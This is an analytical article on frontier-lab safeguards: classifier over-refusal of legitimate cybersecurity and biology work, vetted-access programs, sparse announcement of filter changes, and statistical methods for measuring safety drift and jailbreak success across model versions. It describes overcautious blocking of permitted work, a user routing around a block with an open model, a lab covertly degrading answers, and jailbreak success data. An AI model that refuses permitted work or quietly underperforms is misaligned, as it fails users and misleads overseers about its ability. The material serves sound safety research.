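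The engineer had run into this before, when checking whether publicly available attack code would work against their own services. In the end they used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to confirm the flaw, help fix it and check that the fix worked. According to the post, criminals can also use such models without needing permission.

This is one angry account, and it doesn't show how often such blocks happen. But in the case it describes, the safeguard seems to have only delayed and annoyed the customer. The user owned the product, the flaw was real, and another model did the work anyway.

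Blocking a task that an open model can do mostly inconveniences honest people, since criminals can use the open model instead. That argument is weaker for harder tasks that only the most capable closed models can do, because attackers can't easily replace that help. An open model can clearly handle a one-line repair, but a classifier that reads one conversation often can't distinguish that kind of task from the harder kind, particularly when the first step of a serious attack looks like routine maintenance.

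The labs reply that broad blocking lets them release a model sooner. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. OpenAI also describes starting with conservative safeguards and loosening them as it learns from real use.

For a new model, this is a good argument. A programmer gains access weeks earlier, and a biologist who gets sent to Opus is no worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. The timing also fits, since the improved biology classifier arrived about two months after launch. But the argument depends on the lab finishing a precise classifier later, and releasing the model with broad blocks removes some of the pressure to do so.

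That defense is much less convincing for a patch to a model people already use. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's coding safeguards in June, it took away something programmers had been using and paying for. A better defense of that patch is that the alternative was to keep the model offline, though people still disagree about whether the bypass was serious enough to require either step.

### Verified access

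Both companies try to reduce these problems by loosening safeguards for people they have vetted. Vetting gives the lab information a classifier doesn't have, such as who is asking, where they work and why they need the answer.

In the earlier example, the better classifier wrongly blocked about 51 requests for each harmful one it caught. If vetting made harmful requests ten times rarer, the same classifier would wrongly block about 505 for each one it caught. That's a strong reason to use a more permissive setting for vetted users.

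The benefit to defenders appears large, based on OpenAI's figures. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for vetted defenders, Astra completed every task in a test of finding, analyzing and patching vulnerabilities. On tasks that involve attacking a system with permission, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some safeguards remain at this level, since Astra completed only 3.5% of tasks in a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests.

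Getting access can be difficult, however. The engineer who switched to GLM had looked at Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and objected to almost every condition. Applicants wait several business days for a reply, hand over an ID or passport, and give up any exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules, and Anthropic can still turn them down. A wait of a few days may be acceptable to a company planning a month-long security review, but it makes the program useless to someone who needs to fix a flaw that afternoon and didn't apply in advance.

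Companies with valuable code understandably worry about data retention, but the lab needs some record of what vetted users do to catch misuse. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps this data in cloud storage the customer controls. The system is for enterprise customers and will arrive in phases, so it may not help small developers soon.

Biologists have had even fewer options. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, but it limited its special access program to select institutions with service agreements. It has since replaced that program with Trusted Access for Biology Research, which also accepts only organizations. An independent researcher or student with a good reason to ask may have no institution to apply through.

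In August, Anthropic offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project but still limited those in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. By then it had enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, an access program it was developing with the US government. For now, only a set of US organizations can use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic says it is working to include international partners. Until it does, a vaccine laboratory in another country can't get the model's full help, whatever its credentials.

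Credentials don't prove good intentions. In September, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development. An identity check would have confirmed that they were scientists, so labs have good reason to ask about the intended work as well as the applicant's job, and to keep monitoring after approval, as OpenAI does in its biology program.

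## Which safety changes are announced?

When a lab's system blocks a request it answered last week, the user often can't find out whether the safeguards changed. Labs almost always announce new models, but they announce filter changes much less regularly, and often in a blog post instead of the changelogs that developers read. Anthropic had obvious reasons to publicize its two new classifiers for Fable 5, because the first ended a dispute with the government and the second was good news for users.

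### Where a change might appear

Labs publish several kinds of notice, which cover different parts of the system.

| Notice | New weights? | New system prompt? | Retrained classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model release notes | Usually | Occasionally | Rarely |
| API changelog | Yes, if the model gets a new name or an alias moves | Rarely | Rarely |
| System card and its revisions | Yes, for major releases | Sometimes | Describes the safeguards at release; later changes may be missing |
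| Published system prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Deprecation notice | Only that the old weights are going away | No | No |
| Incident report | Yes, if they were involved | Yes, if it was involved | Yes, if it was involved |

A notice can be short and still be useful. In a one-sentence entry from June 2025 in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI said it was rolling back a version of o4-mini after less than a week because its automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Readers learn which model changed, when and why, but nothing that would help an attacker.

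In January 2026, OpenAI used the same page to announce a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant. The entry describes the intended effect, a more conversational personality, but doesn't include the prompt's wording. Anthropic publishes the text of its apps' default system prompts in its *Release Notes*. OpenAI also announces changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, but those announcements don't include the date a particular model started following the changes.

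System cards go out of date unless the lab revises them. OpenAI (2026) updated its GPT-5.5 card on April 24 to add information about safeguards for API users, but a later change to a classifier could easily make the card inaccurate.

Labs are more careful to announce when they retire a model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company gave two months' notice before retiring Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and requests for that model now return an error. On October 8, Google (2026) deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash and began routing requests for them to newer models. This keeps customers' programs running, but a developer who missed the notice may not realize that a different model is answering.

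Incident reports usually give the most detail. OpenAI explained a change to the weights in its report on the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and xAI identified the responsible lines of the prompt in its report on Grok's antisemitic posts. Both companies published these reports after the failures had become public, so the reports are a poor guide to changes that nobody noticed.

### Four months of changelogs

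The three companies' API changelogs for June through September 2026 give a rough measure of how often developers hear about safeguards. The table below counts the dates with at least one entry and the dates with an entry that mentioned filters, refusals, moderation or safety monitoring. It leaves out access programs for vetted users and ordinary account security, such as expiry dates for API keys. The OpenAI figures come from its *Changelog* (2026).

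| Lab | Dates with entries | Dates mentioning safeguards | What those entries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32 | 3 | Moderation scores, a dashboard of blocked requests, and monitoring of agents that use GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | 43 | 4 | Billing for refusals (twice), the classifiers on Fable 5 at launch, and fallback settings |
| Google | 18 | 1 | Safety settings and attack detection in a tool that lets Gemini operate a computer |

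That makes 8 of the 93 dates, and in these entries no lab announced that it had retrained or adjusted an existing filter. Counting restricted releases would add a few more dates but wouldn't change that result.

The low count doesn't mean that the filters stayed the same. Anthropic alone made at least four significant changes to its safeguards in this period:

- In the week of June 9, it made some hidden limits on Fable 5 visible. The entries for June 11 are about code execution and web search.
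- On July 1, Fable 5 came back with a new cybersecurity classifier. The entry reports that access is restored and links to a statement.
- On August 6, the new biology classifier reached Anthropic's apps and API. The changelog has no entry for it.
- On September 1, Fable 5.1 launched with rules that let it look for software vulnerabilities. The entry covers prices and technical changes, but not the new rules.

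Anthropic described all four elsewhere, so it wasn't hiding them. But a developer who relied on the changelog would have had to work out from one link that a classifier had changed. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for Claude's apps have an August 6 entry about a new feature that scans plugins for malicious content, but nothing about biology.

OpenAI's changelog has similar gaps. The July 9 launch entry for GPT-5.6, for example, leaves out the model's much stricter cybersecurity safeguards. Nobody outside the labs knows how many smaller changes there were, so outsiders can't tell what share the labs announced.

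Labs sometimes disclose details about their safeguards in notices about other subjects. On September 24, Anthropic said it would again charge for some requests that Claude refuses before writing anything. The charge applies to refusals involving biology, frontier AI development, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, three categories in which the company measures few false positives. Cybersecurity refusals stayed free, which suggests that Anthropic was still wrongly blocking more of those requests. The billing notice was also the first changelog entry to mention the frontier AI development category, more than three months after Anthropic introduced limits in that area.

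Developers can get some information about safety changes from their own traffic. OpenAI's dashboard, released in June, shows blocked requests for each user identifier that a developer sends. If blocks doubled overnight, the developer might suspect a new filter, but some users could also have started asking riskier questions.

Labs sometimes write better notices than this. On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images. It named the affected models and recommended that developers rerun their evaluations. The same kind of notice would work well for filters, because a new classifier can affect results just as much, as Mercor found when Fable 5 returned in July.

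### Fable 5's hidden limits

For about a day in June 2026, Anthropic used a safeguard that it deliberately kept users from noticing. The safeguard limited how much Fable 5 would help with frontier AI development, such as designing chips for machine learning or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic was worried that AI could speed up its own development. It also noted that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

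Under these limits, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, without the usual notice or switch to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card's original wording, which lists several ways Anthropic could do this: altering the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in some direction), or applying a small amount of extra training that changes only part of the model.

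Anthropic disclosed the limits in one paragraph of a 319-page system card but hid when they were being applied. A researcher who got a poor answer about training infrastructure couldn't tell whether Fable 5 was bad at the task or Anthropic had made it worse. Anyone measuring the model's skill at AI research would have had the same problem and might have published a score that was too low.

Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also quotes Anthropic's estimate that this traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Those organizations could have had a much larger share of their requests affected. If 0.1% of customers sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all the limited answers, that share would have been about 30%. AI developers probably send more traffic than the average customer, so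 the real share may have been lower, but it could still have been far above 0.03%.

The objections began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they came from both AI safety experts and critics of closed models. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, called the covert loss of access "appalling" and described Anthropic as "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else.

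Howard objects to the restriction itself, and making it visible doesn't answer that objection. Willison (2026) makes a similar point in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcoming the change but saying it would be better to drop these refusals entirely.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release, apologized, and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. The June 11 revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change to these safeguards and updates their description. Few people had time to try the visible version before Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12.

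### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

Even an announced change can be confusing if the model's name stays the same. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT. The coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. Someone who used "GPT-5.6 Sol" in an ordinary chat and then in ChatGPT Work would therefore get two different models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August versions, handles this fairly well. It labels the models "July" and "August" and explains which products use which version. On a difficult test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, the July version of Sol solved 7.6% of problems and the August version 5.3%. Both scores were far below OpenAI's 30% warning level, so the difference has little practical importance, but it helps show that the shared name covers two models.

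The card is less useful for comparing their safety behavior. Its tables on disallowed content and self-harm compare the August models with versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT, but not with July Sol. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7% of the last GPT-5.5 Instant's replies were acceptable, compared with 90.1% of August Sol's, though OpenAI reported no rise in bad responses in its online tests. Neither result shows whether Sol handles self-harm better in ChatGPT or in Codex.

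A user would also have had to find the right document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had entries for the July launch and an August 18 Model Spec update, but nothing for the August 6 models. In the API changelog for August 6, OpenAI wrote that `chat-latest` now pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, and it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol for production use. It didn't mention that the newest ChatGPT model was also called GPT-5.6 Sol.

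OpenAI avoids this problem in other parts of its API. When it pointed the names of two small audio models to newer snapshots in January 2026, it gave the date of the new snapshots and the exact names of the old ones, so developers could switch back. Including the month in the public name, such as "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)", would have prevented most of the confusion in ChatGPT.

### Should labs announce changes to safeguards?

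Anthropic gave a serious argument for secrecy when it explained the hidden limits. If users can see a safeguard working, they can test different requests until they find one that gets through. The lab then has to make the safeguard robust, which takes time and may mean blocking a wider range of requests. If attackers can't tell when they have triggered it, the lab can target it more narrowly and release it sooner. Anthropic said this would mean "very few false positives".

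Announcing a safety change can help attackers. An attacker who reads that a lab has just retrained its cybersecurity classifier knows where to look for new mistakes. If the notice describes the attack that prompted the patch, it also gives the attacker a technique to modify. A notice that a lab has relaxed a filter could be even more useful, because it identifies requests worth trying again.

Attackers can often detect a new filter without an announcement. Someone with a working jailbreak will notice when it stops working, and can run a collection of saved prompts every day to look for changes. Labs also already give everyone feedback that is much more useful for testing a filter than a monthly changelog would be. For example, Anthropic's API immediately reports whether it blocked a request for cybersecurity, biology or another reason.

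Secrecy also makes it hard to check a lab's promise that a filter will have few false positives. Users complain when a visible filter blocks a harmless question, and those complaints help the lab fix the filter. Only the lab can count a hidden filter's mistakes, and it won't hear about many of them because users may just think the model is bad at the task.

Mercor's test of Fable 5 shows the benefit of disclosure. When the model's coding score fell in July, Mercor could attribute the drop to the new classifier because Anthropic had announced it. Without the announcement, the drop might have looked like a worse model or a problem with the benchmark. Safety researchers need this information even more, because when a jailbreak stops working, it could mean that the model has improved, that a filter now catches the prompt, or that the requests are going to a different model.

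Overall, the case for keeping the details of a filter secret is good, but the case for hiding the fact that it changed is weak. A lab could separate the two by publishing a little information immediately and more later:

| When | What the lab could publish |
|---|---|
| Immediately | A version code for the safeguards, included with every API response |
| After a few weeks | The date, the affected models and services, the general subject, whether the filter became stricter or looser, and the effect on harmless requests |
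| Not at all, or much later | The attack behind the change, the exact subjects covered, and the blocking threshold |

The version code would let researchers record that their results came from different systems, even before they knew what had changed. Attackers would learn when to retest their prompts, but retesting already takes little effort. Delaying the explanation would give the lab time to fix close variants of the jailbreak before drawing attention to that area. If the patch might wrongly block many users, the lab should probably explain it sooner so they don't waste time looking for faults in their own work.

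This resembles the compromise Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest for people who find jailbreaks, which is to describe the problem in general terms once the lab has fixed it. Google already explains new Gemini app features under the headings "What" and "Why", and two sentences in that format would be enough to announce most filter changes.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 both require some safety reporting, but neither requires a lab to tell users whenever it retrains a classifier.

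The EU code is voluntary, but under the version published in July 2025, companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that could pose the most serious risks. They have to update the report if something materially undermines their reasons for considering those risks acceptable. A company might have to report greatly loosening a biology filter, but probably not blocking a single new jailbreak. The public may get a summary, which can leave out details that would weaken the company's safeguards if published.

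California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, puts more emphasis on publication. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Retraining a classifier is unlikely to trigger either duty, because it would usually change neither the framework nor the model.

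The California law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents focuses on serious harm, loss of control and models that deceive their developers, so finding a jailbreak wouldn't normally count. Anthropic's promises to the US government after the Fable 5 dispute do cover significant jailbreaks. They also let officials test new safeguards, so officials could know about a patch before the people whose requests it blocks.

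## Does safety behavior hold from one version to the next?

Labs don't announce every change to their safeguards, so an outsider who wants to know whether a model has become safer usually has to test it again. Researchers give the same prompts to successive versions and call a measured change in the answers behavioral drift. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on managing updates from AI providers, uses the term more narrowly, for unintended changes that break something a customer's software relies on. For example, the model may start refusing requests it used to answer.

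Most drift studies compare two whole versions of a model, so they measure the combined effect of everything the lab changed. A jailbreak patch may be only a small part of that.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the researchers knew which one they were testing. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models shouldn't answer directly and labeled every reply by hand. They then repeated the questions using AIM, the jailbreak with the most votes on the JailbreakChat website.

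| Share of questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain questions | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain questions | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much safer on both tests, though a famous public jailbreak still got direct answers to nearly a third of the questions. The same jailbreak worked almost every time on GPT-3.5, which many people were still using. GPT-3.5 also directly answered six more of the 100 plain questions than before, but that could be chance. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4, but they couldn't check.

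The paper also reported steep declines in ability, but some of these look more like changes in format or habit. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, despite an instruction to write only code, and the automatic checker couldn't read them. When the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, which suggests that GPT-4 had become better at writing code even though it followed that instruction less well.

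The model's score for telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. Half of the test numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite, so it got about half of them right without doing any mathematics. It had also stopped working through the steps when asked to. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap.

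Safety tests can go wrong in the same way. In June, GPT-4's replies to the sensitive questions averaged about 140 characters, down from more than 600, partly because it had stopped explaining its refusals. A program that detected refusals by their wording could have reported this new style as a change in safety. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by reading the replies by hand.

### Eight models that accept images

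Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to four models that accept text and images, and later to each model's successor. Twenty-six professional red-teamers wrote the prompts, which cover illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior. Half of the prompts include an image, and the other half are text-only versions of the same requests. Raters judged how harmful each response was without knowing which model had written it.

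| Older and newer model | Attack success, all prompts | Prompts with an image | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% to 27% (+8) | 9% to 27% (+18) | 30% to 26% (−4) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% to 19% (+10) | 5% to 19% (+14) | 12% to 20% (+8) |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% (−7) | 61% to 50% (−11) | 63% to 60% (−3) |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% (−5) | 47% to 35% (−12) | 31% to 33% (+2) |

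The changes that the paper gives as percentages are in percentage points. In relative terms, Claude's attack success rate roughly doubled and GPT's rose by about 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest rate of the four newer models.

GPT's overall rise came entirely from prompts with images. A lab that tested only text would have concluded that GPT-5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o.

The paper's main text and appendix give different rates for the older models. For GPT-4o on text-only prompts, the rate is 4.3% in the main text and 30% in the appendix. The table above uses the appendix figures, which match the changes that Ford and colleagues report. If the lower figure is right, GPT-5 was much worse than GPT-4o on text as well. The number of raters also fell from 17 to 12 between the two phases, and the smaller group may have judged harm more or less strictly.

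The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. A refusal always counts as harmless, so some of the rise in harmful answers may be a side effect of reducing unnecessary refusals. The models still gave those harmful answers, but the answers aren't evidence that someone broke a safeguard that used to work.

### One name, two dates

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a marked change behind a single alias while studying how chatbots respond to people who are becoming delusional. The study built on SpiralBench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a troubled user for 20 turns and the chatbot replies. GPT-5 then grades the replies for harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behavior, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

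The original SpiralBench tests took place in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch. Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of the conversations in early October, using the same API name, `gpt-5-chat-latest`. Harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior by about ten to one in August, but helpful behavior was well ahead in October.

The researchers also tested ChatGPT-4o on both dates, and its results stayed roughly the same. This makes it less likely that the simulated user or the grader caused the reversal, since a change in either should have affected both models. The reversal is too large to dismiss easily, although fourteen conversations is a small sample and human graders saw a narrower gap in October, with helpful behavior scoring about 2.6 times as high as harmful behavior.

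According to OpenAI's documentation, this alias points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using, so an update under the same name was to be expected. The apparent change was an improvement, but it left a safety result from August badly out of date by October.

Pinning a model version is supposed to keep its behavior constant, but the systems around the model may still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers from a pinned version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026. One measure of bias roughly halved, while another stayed the same to three decimal places. When asked for a low level of reasoning, the model wrote 279 characters of reasoning in June and none in August. In August it also refused two veterinary questions that it had answered in June. Two questions are very little evidence about safety, and a new classifier could have caused the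 refusals without any change to the weights.

### Do old exploits come back?

A reopened exploit is an attack that worked, stopped working after a fix, and later worked again. Showing that this has happened requires testing the same attack at least three times. Ford and colleagues tested two generations of each model with prompts written for their study, so the rises they found for GPT and Claude aren't evidence of reopened exploits. They are better evidence that weaknesses in the older models were worse in the newer ones.

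Comparing only two versions can also miss a setback in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code, tracks the gap between how well models' code works and how secure it is. This gap narrowed between the first and newest versions of models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. But it had widened in the middle versions, a setback that appeared when the researchers gave each model 50 attempts at a task but not when they gave it one.

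The best evidence against widespread reopening of old jailbreaks comes from *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 GPT and Llama models using 60 harmful questions. Newer models were harder to jailbreak overall, and the trend was especially clear within each family.

Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model understood the harmful question and answered it completely. The definition of success matters because automatic graders give very different results. On one set of 330 responses, a grader used in earlier research missed every successful jailbreak. Another caught nearly all of them, but more than three-quarters of the responses it flagged were not successful jailbreaks. Using different graders for two versions of a model could easily create a false trend or hide a real one.

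Under the strict rule, small models sometimes do well because they can't follow a complicated jailbreak prompt, which doesn't make them safe. Labs are also most likely to have trained against published attacks, so the decline may not extend to new ones.

FAR.AI's results look stable too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or the Claude and GPT models that followed them. An attack counted as universal only if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, so a model could become noticeably less safe without testers finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, however, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

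*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the closest thing to a weakness that shrank and came back. Franco, who runs a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Claude models on the same 7,826 harmful requests with two automated attacks, one that makes a single attempt per request and one that keeps trying. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

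| Result | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Success rate, single attempt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Success rate, repeated attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Attacks that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Single attempt, counting only attacks that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Repeated attempts, counting only attacks that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

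Fable 5 looks best partly because it often returned empty replies. Some of those may have come from Anthropic's classifiers rather than the model. When Franco counted only the attacks that got a non-empty reply, the three models did about equally well against repeated attempts, but Fable 5.1 was still far more vulnerable to a single attempt.

Fable 5.1 improved on child safety requests, where the success rate under repeated attempts fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5%. An overall score would have hidden this improvement because results got worse in other areas.

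Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so a better attacker may explain some of the rise. Franco reasonably replies that a stronger attacker should not have done worse on child safety, but an attacker can be better at one subject and worse at another. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done this. Franco is confident that Fable 5.1 is weaker, but not about how much weaker. Because the attacking model writes its own prompts, even a cleaner comparison would show only that a type of weakness had returned, not that a particular exploit had.

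Published evidence that patched exploits have reopened is thin, but there is fairly good evidence that a new version can be weaker than the last against some kinds of attack. OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and found no material regressions, then saw some loss of resistance in GPT-6.2. That loss was a drop in the average, which doesn't show that any single patched attack started working again. The Claude jailbreak that reportedly still worked after Anthropic marked it "resolved" may never have stopped working.

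### Telling drift from noise

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same version may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers scored ten replies to each jailbreak prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. If a single jailbreak fails in June and works in August, that is therefore weak evidence that the model was updated.

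The simplest way to measure noise is to test an unchanged model twice. Chen and colleagues did this with an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so the change between versions was clearly larger than the noise.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, includes this check, which he calls a null test, in a more complete method. Kaplan, an adjunct lecturer at Stanford, wrote 30 questions to test whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs and another 30 to test whether it accepts human oversight, with six wordings of each question. For a third test, he used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark, with one wording of each. Another model labels the replies, and Kaplan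 compares the versions' answers to each prompt.

Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points in their share of acceptable answers. Results for one model also varied by up to about 3 points across servers. Someone testing a commercial model usually can't choose the server, so a reported change of 2 or 3 points may mean nothing unless the tester has also measured this variation.

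Comparing answers to the same prompts also reveals changes that don't show up in an average. On a medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between March and June 2023, but 27.9% of its answers changed. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) defines a measure of drift as the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 prompts, and its successor gives them to 80. The successor might still fail on the original 50 and also fail on 30 more, in which case 3% of the outcomes changed. Or the lab might have fixed all 50 while 80 other prompts now fail, in which case 13% changed. The failure rate rises by 3 percentage points either way, so it doesn't show whether the lab fixed the original failures.

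These two cases also differ in how certain the rise is. If *b* prompts get worse, *c* prompts get better and there are *n* in total, the standard error of the change, a measure of its likely random error, is

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

A 95% uncertainty range extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured change. If the new version fails on 30 prompts that the old one handled safely, and nothing else changes, the range for the 3-point rise is about 1.9 to 4.1 points. If there are 80 new failures and 50 old failures no longer occur, the range is about 0.8 to 5.2 points.

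Running the same version twice shows how many outcomes change without an update. If 7% do, then a 10% change after an update is much weaker evidence that the update altered the model's behavior than it seems.

A finding of "no change" needs an uncertainty range too. Kaplan reports how large a change could have gone unnoticed. With 30 questions, he could not rule out a change of 5 points for some comparisons, so he says only that he detected no change. Many claims that a new model is "as safe as" the last one would be more useful if they included such a figure.

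### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an update has raised a model's rate of harmful answers from 5% to 8%. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. If the tester uses separate sets of independent prompts, the number needed for each version is approximately

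*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With the numbers filled in, this is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,060

The same formula gives a rough idea of which earlier comparisons were large enough.

| Change in the rate | Example | Prompts needed per version |
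|---|---|---|
| 0.4% to 0.9% | A rare harmful behavior that becomes twice as common | About 4,000 |
| 39% to 34% | Qwen models in the image study | About 1,450 |
| 5% to 8% | The rise calculated above | About 1,060 |
| 19% to 27% | GPT models in the image study | About 430 |
| 2% to 8% | GPT-3.5 on plain sensitive questions in 2023 | About 200 |
| 9% to 19% | Claude models in the image study | About 185 |

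Ford and colleagues used 726 prompts, but these are 363 requests in two forms, so the effective number of independent prompts is between 363 and 726. That is plenty to detect Claude's rise and about enough to detect GPT's, but too few to be confident about Qwen's improvement. Chen and colleagues used 100 sensitive questions, which is half the number needed to detect GPT-3.5's increase reliably but more than enough to detect GPT-4's large drop.

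Testing both versions on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. If an update only turned some safe answers into harmful ones, about 250 prompts would probably be enough to detect a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 8%. If the update also fixed many old failures, the tester would need about as many prompts as with a separate set for each version.

Rewording a question doesn't add as much information as writing a new one, because a model tends to answer all the wordings alike. In Kaplan's data, this similarity made the variance of some comparisons up to three times as large as it would be with independent answers. He also found that most of the noise came from the models being tested, not from the model that graded their answers, so more questions would improve precision more than a better grader would.

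With only 35 harmful requests, Kaplan's own test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. A safeguard could get considerably worse without such a test showing it. Large automated attacks like Franco's use far more prompts but have other weaknesses, such as the change of attacker.

### Reasoning can hide a change

Kaplan also found that a model can change substantially and still pass the same test. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. He varied only the share of subtly harmful answers from run to run. He then asked unrelated questions about whether the model would seek more resources or influence than it needed.

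The table shows how many points the share of acceptable answers fell, compared with the same model trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning switched on | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice seemed unchanged with reasoning on but was 30 points worse with reasoning off. Its internal activations had also shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, which supports the view that the change was present even with reasoning on.

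In a separate experiment with the 75% version, about 256 tokens of reasoning (a few paragraphs at most) hid most of the effect, cutting the measured drop from 21 points to 5. Kaplan looked for replies in which the model planned something harmful and then gave a harmless answer, but he found signs of this in under 2%.

One possible explanation is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so the training mostly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that when the model reasons first, the effects of its original safety training can correct the answer it would otherwise have given. In either case, reasoning would be a useful safeguard, but an operator could remove it by accident, since companies often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money.

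Testers should therefore try each version with reasoning on and off, where the lab allows it, and report the setting. This is more urgent given the Claude Sonnet 4.6 result, in which the amount of reasoning apparently changed while the model's name and the requested setting stayed the same. After such a change, a safety test could give a different result even if the weights were identical.

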